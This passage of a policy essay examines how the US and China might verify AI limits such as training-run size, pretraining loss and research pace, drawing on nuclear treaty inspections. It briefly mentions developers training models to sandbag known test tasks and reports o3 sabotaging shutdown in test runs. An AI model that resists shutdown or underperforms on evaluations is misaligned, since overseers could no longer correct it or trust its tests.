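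The results would probably differ. Suppose a model solves a typical task 20% of the time. The American team gives it one attempt at each task and reports a score of 20%. The Chinese team gives it five attempts and counts a task as solved if any succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the model fails all five with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the Chinese team reports 67%. If both governments had agreed to worry about any model above 50%, the Chinese government would consider this one dangerous and the American government would consider it fairly safe. The error is similar to reading a Soviet explosion with the Nevada formula. Differences in the tools the model may use or the time it has for each task could also cause it.

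A shared testing method would let American and Chinese scientists interpret a score the same way, though their governments would still have to decide which score is too high. It would not reveal what either country's unreleased models can do, and those may be much more capable than the public ones. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tasks known in advance, so the teams should keep some tasks secret until the day of the test.

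## Choosing a limit that both sides want and can check

Even if American and Chinese experts interpret a test score the same way, they need a limit to compare it with, and both governments have to want that limit. Verification can reassure governments that already share an interest in restraint, but, as Daley points out, it cannot create that interest.

Such an interest can develop within a few years. In June 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences against long-range missiles. Kosygin saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people, and Soviet engineers were already building a defence around Moscow. In August 1969 the US Senate, by a single vote, let President Nixon go ahead with an American system. Soviet leaders now faced an expensive race with a richer rival, while many American senators doubted that either system would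 work. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. The American programme, which Nixon's officials credited with changing minds in Moscow, was probably only part of the reason, because the Soviet government had agreed to talks in 1968, before the Senate vote.

The United States and China may not have reached that point on AI. Daley thinks a government has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a lead in AI to become large and permanent, because warning its rival would give up part of that lead. A government that is behind would welcome monitoring. He therefore considers a smaller bargain than a cap, in which each side would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other confirm the declarations, but could still build what it liked. Both might want this if neither felt sure of staying ahead and both feared the consequences of reacting to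 a surprise.

### How proof of compliance gives away secrets

Two governments that want the same limit may still fail to agree on it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the need for monitoring. A state must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. They find this trade-off in the disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

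Iraq is probably the clearest case. UN inspectors spent most of the 1990s looking for its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. To find what Iraq was hiding, they had to learn how its security services, which also guarded Saddam Hussein, moved documents and equipment. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed buildings that belonged to those services. Within weeks, newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services. Iraq had repeatedly lied to the inspectors, but its complaint that they were helping its enemies had some basis.

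The earlier example of a weapon that chooses its own targets shows how the trade-off can prevent an agreement. Mutual restraint was worth 2 more to each side than an arms race, and with a penalty of 5 for getting caught, honesty became the better choice once the chance of detection reached 40%. Suppose each inspection adds ten percentage points to that chance, so the two sides need four. If each inspection reveals secrets worth 0.3 to the host, the host loses 1.2 in total, which is less than the 2 it gains from restraint, so the agreement is still worth having. If each reveals secrets worth 0.8, the host loses 3.2, and both governments are better off in an arms race, even though both would prefer restraint if it didn't require inspections.

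### Two tests for a technology

The technology partly determines how bad the trade-off is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes two tests. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, as the paper notes, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the two look alike, monitors have to get closer. *Integration* is how deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy have built the technology into their other activities. Deep integration makes each inspection riskier for the inspected country, because the inspector sees so much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

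A missile silo does well on both tests because it has no civilian use and stands apart from other industry. A fermenter does badly on both. Daley notes that it can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain valuable commercial processes. Chlorine is similar, since waterworks need it and armies used it as a weapon in 1915.

AI chips fall somewhere in between. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs a big building and power supply, so it is fairly easy to find. But its operators might use it to answer customers' questions, train a new model and analyse intelligence in the same week. An inspector who learned enough to tell these uses apart would also learn how the AI laboratory works and how much computing power the armed forces could borrow in a crisis.

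### Why the problems can feed each other

Daley's main argument, published in August 2026, is that solving one of these problems in AI can make another worse. Suppose Chinese data centres report their total chip use every day, so that the United States can check China's declarations of large training runs. An American analyst with a good AI system could combine the totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers to work out when a laboratory's run had failed. China might respond by reporting only monthly totals. That would make it easier to hide a run, American opponents of the agreement would point this out, and Washington would ask for more access than it had at first. Better AI would speed up each round by improving both the checking and the spying.

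He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected side confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls *filterability*. He admits nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state.

This spiral can be avoided. When American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, the extra access helped settle an old argument without starting a new one. But they were measuring yield in kilotons, and a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. AI developers get more out of the same number of calculations every year, so an agreed limit on calculations would gradually lose its meaning.

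### Six candidate limits

Limits on AI differ so much that it is more useful to ask whether each one can be verified than to ask about "AI" as a whole. The table compares six that governments or companies have discussed.

| Possible limit | What could the other side observe? | What would proof require a state to reveal? | Who has asked for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing inside the command system | Launch procedures, communications and warning software | Both governments, at Lima in 2024 |
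| Human involvement in military action | The attack, but usually not who approved it | Weapon software, and what a weapon does when it loses contact | Bessent, by his account of Shenzhen |
| Testing before release | The release itself, and the model's behaviour if anyone can download it | Test methods and unreleased models | Bessent expects an exchange of practices |
| Size of training runs | Large data centres and their power use | Chip numbers, records of use and spare capacity | Outside experts; neither government |
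| Pretraining loss | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it | The model's score, and probably the model itself | OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Pace of automated AI research | New releases, months after the research | Work records, staff, agents' tasks and the use of chips | AI company leaders and employees |

The two military rules, on drones and nuclear launch, are the closest to what the governments have already discussed, but an outsider could check very little about either. This matters more for drones, because the temptation to cheat is greater.

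Testing before release looks like the easiest place to start, although it would treat the two countries unequally. American officials can already download and test many Chinese models without permission. The best American models run only on the companies' own computers, so Chinese officials would have to take an American agency's word for its test results. A release rule would also exclude models that companies use only internally. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

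### The size of training runs

A limit on training runs is attractive because it can be stated as a number. Developers measure a run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and the best-known threshold is 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report runs above that threshold. California uses the same figure in its 2025 law on advanced models.

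Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. In 100 days it performs:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds × 100 days ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations

At 3.46 × 10²¹ operations per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster needs about 40 megawatts, which would be quite hard for a state to hide.

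But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the cluster shrinks quickly:

| Time since signing | Operations for the same capability | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
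| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1 megawatt |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with a cluster that uses no more power than a large office building. The developer could also run all 29,000 chips, stay within the limit, and train a model that would have taken 36 times as many operations when the treaty was signed.

The number of chips needed may fall more slowly for small clusters, because some new techniques help mainly with very large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run only 1.1 times more efficient but a very large one four times more efficient. If the yearly gain were fourfold rather than sixfold, the developer would still need only about 1,800 chips after two years.

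The 10²⁶ threshold is already too high to cover much of what companies release. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the size of Anthropic's training runs had typically been too high. Analysts had therefore been misjudging the runs even though no one was trying to deceive them.

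On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶. Both points seem right. A 10²⁶ limit might still affect the most powerful models, but a state could stay below it and remain a serious competitor.

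Nuclear negotiators also ran into trouble by limiting what was convenient to count. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. The agreement set no limit on warheads, which could not be counted by satellite. Between 1970 and 1975, the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with new ones that could each carry three. This let it add as many as 1,100 warheads without building a launcher, and the Soviet Union soon did much the same.

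The two governments could lower an AI threshold every year to keep up, but at 800 chips it would cover many ordinary companies and universities. They could also limit all the compute that a developer spends on research, including thousands of small experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so this would constrain developers more than a limit on single runs, but it would also require much more access. For a first agreement, 10²⁶ or some lower number, reviewed yearly, would probably work better as a trigger for declaring a run than as a ceiling. If the number became outdated, a trigger would produce fewer warnings, but a ceiling could give both governments false confidence that they had limited AI's capabilities.

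### Pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the model instead of the chips, by having developers compare their models' *pretraining loss* (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so better models have lower losses. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

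Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

A loss limit would capture improvements in efficiency that a compute limit misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute alone for this reason. But Davidmanheim points out that companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, each with a total loss of 100. If one company cuts the passage into 130 tokens, its model scores 0.77 per token. If the other cuts it into 200, its model scores 0.50 and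 seems much better. Measuring the loss per character on a shared text could fix this, but the text would have to stay secret, because a developer could train a model on it in advance.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model practises tasks and learns from its results, which can greatly improve its abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies used different texts and test settings, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards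 more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own.

Progress can also speed up after the parties have chosen a numerical limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If negotiators had set a limit 0.05 below the loss of the best model at the time, developers would have needed more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but only about four months at the new one.

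Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thinks the disclosure is worthwhile because it encourages shared safety measures. OpenAI chose to publish that curve, whereas a foreign inspector would want to test the model itself to check the published number.

### The pace of automated AI research

Many people in the industry worry less about any single model than about AI systems that help build their successors. Limiting this use of AI would address the danger more directly, but it happens almost entirely inside companies, so a limit would be hard for the other country to check.

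In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept it up. He stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. To check compliance, a Chinese monitor would have to know when Anthropic finished a model and what its staff then asked it to do, and an American monitor would need the same information about a Chinese company.

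Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In one of their illustrations, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Each company would log every job on its chips and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. The logs would record who ran each job, on which model and with what data, which is information that auditors would need but spies would also want.

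AI developers may withhold sensitive information even when they invite outside evaluators. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the American company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic would surely be more careful with inspectors from a rival country, and a Chinese company would have the same concern about American inspectors.

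METR's result was also imprecise. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. If a treaty had capped the pace at 1.5 times the previous one, METR could not have said confidently whether Anthropic had complied.

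Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that companies could publish regularly: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. These could show a trend even if no single figure were exact enough to base a limit on. The two governments might begin by asking their own companies for such figures and comparing definitions with each other. They would not need to exchange the numbers at first.

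### The case against any AI limit

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Washington should not negotiate limits at all. They wrote the paper in July for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control.

Dodge and Hochberg first argue that AI isn't a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design, and an inspector would find no change in any inventory. This is a strong objection to limits on how people use a model, but a weaker one to limits on chips. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on hardware, cloud services and skilled people, and someone would have to track all three. They describe current enforcement as leaky, citing alleged smuggling through Singapore and at least eleven Chinese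 organisations that tried to rent restricted chips. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will also struggle to enforce export controls.

Their second argument is that China would cheat while American courts forced American companies to comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. The risk is real, since the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But that ban had no inspections, so the case also supports accepting only limits that each side can check. The Versailles example is different because the other powers knew about the violations and did little, which no monitoring system can prevent.

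Dodge and Hochberg argue that China supports arms control because it is behind and wants to slow the leader down. They would rather the United States deny China chips and move as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. Their argument depends on how long the United States can stay ahead. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* puts the American lead in the most advanced models at months rather than years. Lifland thinks that making very advanced AI safe could require many years of slower development. A lead of months cannot provide that time, so he considers a deal with China probably necessary. If a few months would be enough, the case for negotiating a limit becomes much weaker.

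Denying chips to China also does nothing about accidents in American laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 test runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 when it had. These were artificial tests of an old model, and Dodge and Hochberg take the results as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI. But both o3 and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

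On present evidence, the case against a broad treaty on AI is good, but the case against a narrow agreement to declare large training runs is much weaker. Declaring a run would not slow an American company down. China would learn something about American plans, but the United States would also learn something about China's, and either could withdraw if the other stopped cooperating.

### What the two sides seem to want

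The clearest demand for a way to slow AI down has come from the people building it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People outside the companies told Nolan that no company could credibly do so alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground.

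The statement's signers had not agreed on how pacing would work. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so supporters and opponents argue about different things. The statement is good evidence that companies want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't identify a limit they would accept.

In its talks with China, the American government has not asked for a limit on its own companies' models, and Trump opposes global regulation. Xi has repeatedly called for closer coordination, and in 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules. But Beijing has not publicly offered to cap a Chinese training run or declare one in advance.

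Each government's actions also help show what it wants. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers who could not import these chips had been renting them abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new restrictions to test the two countries' improved relations.

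Washington evidently wants a limit on compute, but only if it applies to China alone. Beijing wants fewer restrictions on its access to technology, but not unconditionally. Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. CSIS reports that none had arrived by May 2026 because the Chinese authorities were restricting purchases, even though the Commerce Department had reportedly licensed some buyers.

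These preferences could change. New Books Network's "Jane Vaynman, *Enemies in Agreement*" describes Vaynman's argument that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A serious accident might also change preferences, as the Cuban missile crisis did on the test ban.

### Export controls as a bargaining condition

Easing chip controls is the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in exchange for a limit. The controls hurt some Chinese developers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power.

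But Washington can bargain with chip controls only if China believes it might lift them. Nixon could trade away most of his planned missile defences because he was willing to live without them. Dodge and Hochberg want chip controls to last as long as possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports coordination with China on safety but would also keep the export controls. China would then have to find limits or monitoring worth accepting without any easing of those controls in return. It might accept a reporting channel on those terms, but probably not a limit that locked in an American lead.

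The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a middle course. Its members may not sell certain dangerous chemicals to countries outside the treaty, so a country that joins accepts inspections but also gains access to trade. A similar arrangement for AI could use the licences that the November rule already requires. Washington could license a data centre in Malaysia, for example, to serve a Chinese company if the operator kept records of large training runs and let a neutral body check them. The company would get reliable access to advanced chips, and the United States would get some warning of what the company was training.

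The arrangement would not cover data centres inside China, where a developer could do its most sensitive work. Dodge and Hochberg would object that it helps China catch up. Beijing could also object, since only Chinese companies would have their work recorded. China would probably ask for the same records from an American company's data centre, and Washington has given no sign that it would agree.

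## How nuclear treaties count and inspect weapons

Nuclear negotiators also had to find checks that both sides would accept in the same form. The United States and the Soviet Union began in 1972 with limits that satellites could check. Over the next two decades they added lists of weapons, permanent monitors and visits by inspectors, usually because they wanted to limit something that satellites could not count. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes a verifiable treaty as an "interlocking web" of rules that make cheating more complicated, more expensive or quicker to detect. A state that hid a missile from satellites would also have to keep it off its lists and away from inspectors.

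| Agreement | Main limits | Checks it added | Short-notice inspections a year, for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | A freeze on missile launchers | Satellites, and a duty not to interfere with them | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Exchanged data, observed destruction, short-notice visits, monitors at a factory gate | 20, then 15, then 10 |
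| START, 1991 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads under its counting rules | Identifiers on mobile missiles, warhead inspections, recordings of test flights | 28 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 deployed warheads; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Identifiers on every missile and bomber, counts of actual warheads | 18 |

### Satellites and the duty not to hide things

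*National technical means* are the satellites, radars, listening posts and other remote sensors a state uses to collect information without the other side's help. The SALT I agreements relied on them but did not define them, probably because neither government wanted to discuss its spy satellites in public. The US government did not officially admit to having photographic satellites until 1978.

Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to impede them by deliberate concealment. Both could keep their normal building practices, so they could still disagree about what counted as concealment. From 1973, American crews upgrading Minuteman missile silos put large shelters over them to keep the weather off. The Soviet Union complained that its satellites could not see the work. American officials denied hiding anything, but in 1977 they cut the size of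 the shelters by almost half.

The Americans also complained about new silos at Soviet missile bases, which they suspected were extra launchers that the freeze would have banned. The Soviets said the silos were launch control posts, and later intelligence supported this. The two governments handled both cases in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum they had set up in 1972 for questions about compliance.

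Silos were easy to count in satellite photographs because they are large, take many months to build and don't move. Missiles on trucks were much harder to count. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. Crews could hide it in a garage or a forest, so the United States wanted more than photographs before it would sign a treaty on such weapons.

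### The INF Treaty: inspectors on the ground

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The treaty's complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling would have been, because finding a single banned missile after that date would prove a breach without inspectors having to count the rest.

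Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with photographs and technical data. Inspectors visited the listed sites in the summer of 1988 to check that the lists were accurate. They then watched crews burn, crush, cut up or blow up the missiles. The owner could first remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment, so the treaty eliminated missiles and launchers but no warheads.

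Short-notice inspections guarded against missiles returning to the old bases. A team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country, named the site only after landing, and had to reach it within nine hours. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185.

The treaty also put foreign monitors at a missile factory in each country for up to 13 years. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near one at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a similar first stage, so the Americans could check any vehicle leaving the plant that was big enough to carry an SS-20. From 1990 they could also X-ray missile canisters. The monitors never needed to go inside the factory,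 which made the arrangement easier to accept.

All inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. The treaty itself ended in 2019, after a dispute over a new Russian missile.

### START and New START: deciding what counts as one

A ceiling on warheads needs a rule for counting them. START counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, regardless of how many each one actually carried. For a new type, that number was the most warheads it had carried in a test flight, according to the treaty text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile.

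If a submarine carried 20 missiles of a type that START counted as having eight warheads each, but the navy had loaded only four on each, START would count 160 warheads. New START would count the 80 actually loaded. This was more accurate but harder to check, because inspectors had to look under the nose cone instead of only identifying the missile.

New START kept a fixed count of one warhead per bomber, even though a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so a count of actual weapons would have given zero. The limit of 1,550 warheads therefore relied partly on a counting convention, and both countries could have delivered more without breaking the treaty.

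Every missile and bomber also had a *unique identifier*, in effect a serial number. According to the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the number with its own technology, could never change it, and had to repeat it on the missile's canister or container. An inspector who found a number that was unlisted, or listed for another base, could ask about that specific discrepancy.

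The two sides exchanged full lists every six months and sent notices in between. They had five days to report that a missile had left its launcher, and had to give 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory. The warning gave the other side time to point a satellite at the factory. Satellites also helped confirm that weapons had been destroyed. Under START, the United States cut up surplus B-52s in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them.

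The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that only two of START's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact in the new treaty. New START dropped the permanent factory monitors and cut yearly inspections from 28 to 18. In reply, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* pointed out that some of the new inspections collected in one visit information that had previously required two.

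The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American officer, as saying that there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility under New START as under START. This is true only on a generous count, in which each of New START's ten visits to operational bases counts as two. START had 28 inspections for 70 sites, or 0.40 per site. New START had 18 for 35 Russian sites, or 0.51 per site, which rises to 0.80 if the base visits are counted twice. The loss of the factory monitors mattered more, because a notice from the country that owns the missiles is weaker evidence than a foreign monitor at the factory gate. But identifiers and satellites partly made up for the loss, and Russia was by then building few missiles.

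### One inspection at a missile base

Each side could make ten "Type One" inspections a year, at bases with operational weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections, mostly at storage, repair and test sites. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* sets out each step of an inspection. Suppose an American team wants to check a Russian base with missiles in silos.

1. **Notice.** The Americans announce, at least 32 hours ahead, that up to ten inspectors will land at one of two agreed airports. They don't say which base they want to see.
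2. **Choice of base.** Russian escorts check the team's equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base in writing.
3. **Freeze.** Within an hour of that deadline, the base must stop moving missiles and any closed vehicle big enough to hold one. Nobody may open a silo or start adding or removing warheads. If fewer than half of the base's missiles are present, the Americans can choose another base or go home without using up an inspection.
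4. **Declaration.** The Russians have 24 hours to bring the team to the base. There they hand over a written list giving the number of warheads on every deployed missile.
5. **Choice of missile.** Only then does the leader choose one missile. The leader may also choose one silo that the Russians have declared empty.
6. **Count.** The team uses a satellite positioning receiver to confirm that it is at the right silo and watches from within 50 metres as the door opens. The Russians remove the front section, which holds the warheads, and cover each warhead. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to look at it from no more than five metres away.
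7. **Report.** Both sides sign off any measurements and record the result. If either thinks that the other broke the rules during the visit, it can add a statement, and the other can add a reply.

The inspection works mainly because of the order of steps 3 to 5. The Russians have to commit to a number for every missile before they know which one the Americans will open, and the freeze prevents them from correcting a false number afterwards. If the list gives four warheads for the chosen missile and the team counts five, the Russians can't easily explain the difference. Inspecting one silo therefore tells the Americans something about the whole list, though how much depends on how many missiles might carry more warheads than listed.

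The inspectors could not choose a second missile, see a bare warhead or take their own photographs. If they still had a question about an object, the Russians had to photograph it on request and attach the picture to the report. Inspectors could speak to base staff only through the escorts. They could not visit warhead stores or count the thousands of warheads in reserve, because New START did not limit those.

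The inspectors could rarely measure radiation. If a missile carried decoys or ballast that the Russians had declared non-nuclear, the Russians could let the inspectors hold a neutron detector between seven centimetres and two metres from the object and take two readings. The object passed if the average was no higher than a limit based on natural background radiation. The inspectors had no right to take the same readings from a warhead, because that might have revealed something about its design.

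### How inspectors checked warheads without learning their secrets

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American inspectors used neutron measurements under the INF Treaty to tell banned SS-20 missiles from legal SS-25s. The two missiles looked the same inside their canisters, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Inspectors measured neutrons at several points along the outside of the canister. Three warheads produced a different pattern from one, so the inspectors could identify the missile without opening the canister. Moscow could allow the measurements because they were too crude to show how the warheads worked.

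The host also had to trust the instrument. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that before a detector was first used under START, the inspecting side had to hand over one of each item so that the host could examine or buy it. Inspectors worried that a large, stiff cover could hide an extra warhead, and the Americans were unhappy with the one that Russia used on the SS-25. The US Department of Defense has published an understanding under which the Russians would allow extra measurements of that cover and use seals to show that nobody had altered it since its demonstration.

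A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would need a better way to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead. The radiation that proves this also reveals secrets about the warhead's design. From the 1990s, American, Russian and British scientists worked on *information barriers* to protect those secrets. A detector inside a sealed box measures the radiation in full, and a simple computer shows only a green or red light for each agreed question, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000.

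The difficult part is agreeing on who builds the inspection device. The host worries that a foreign device will store secret data, and the inspector worries that the host's device will pass any object. Britain and Norway therefore began designing one together in 2007, using a harmless radioactive source in place of a weapon.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting the secret at all. It compares an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one taken straight from a deployed missile. The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through the object into a grid of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the number of counts that a genuine warhead would leave missing from, say, 1,000:

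| | Loaded in advance | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Detector B | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 500 | 700 |

With a genuine warhead, every detector shows 1,000, give or take random noise, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. With a fake, the totals are uneven. To keep the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the method requires it to prepare several identical sets, and the inspector chooses which to use on the accepted warhead and which on the suspect object. A set loaded for a fake would then probably give uneven totals on the accepted warhead. Physicists tested the method in 2016 with metal cubes instead of warheads. No arms control treaty has yet used it, or any information barrier, to inspect warheads.

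### How New START ended

Washington and Moscow had carried out 328 New START inspections when they paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty allowed either side to exempt a base temporarily in exceptional circumstances, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis* gives damage from a natural disaster as an example. In August 2022 Russia used this clause to exempt all its bases, arguing that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel.

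In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty, its first such finding since 2011. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both governments said they would still keep to the treaty's limits.

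The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. American officials could not be much more definite because they could no longer send a team to open a silo.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. When the six months ended, no talks were under way. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In late September, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (*Kremlin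 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

At Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi also met Putin, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches had no expiry date, so it outlived New START, but nothing has replaced that treaty's inspections, lists or ceilings.

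### China's record

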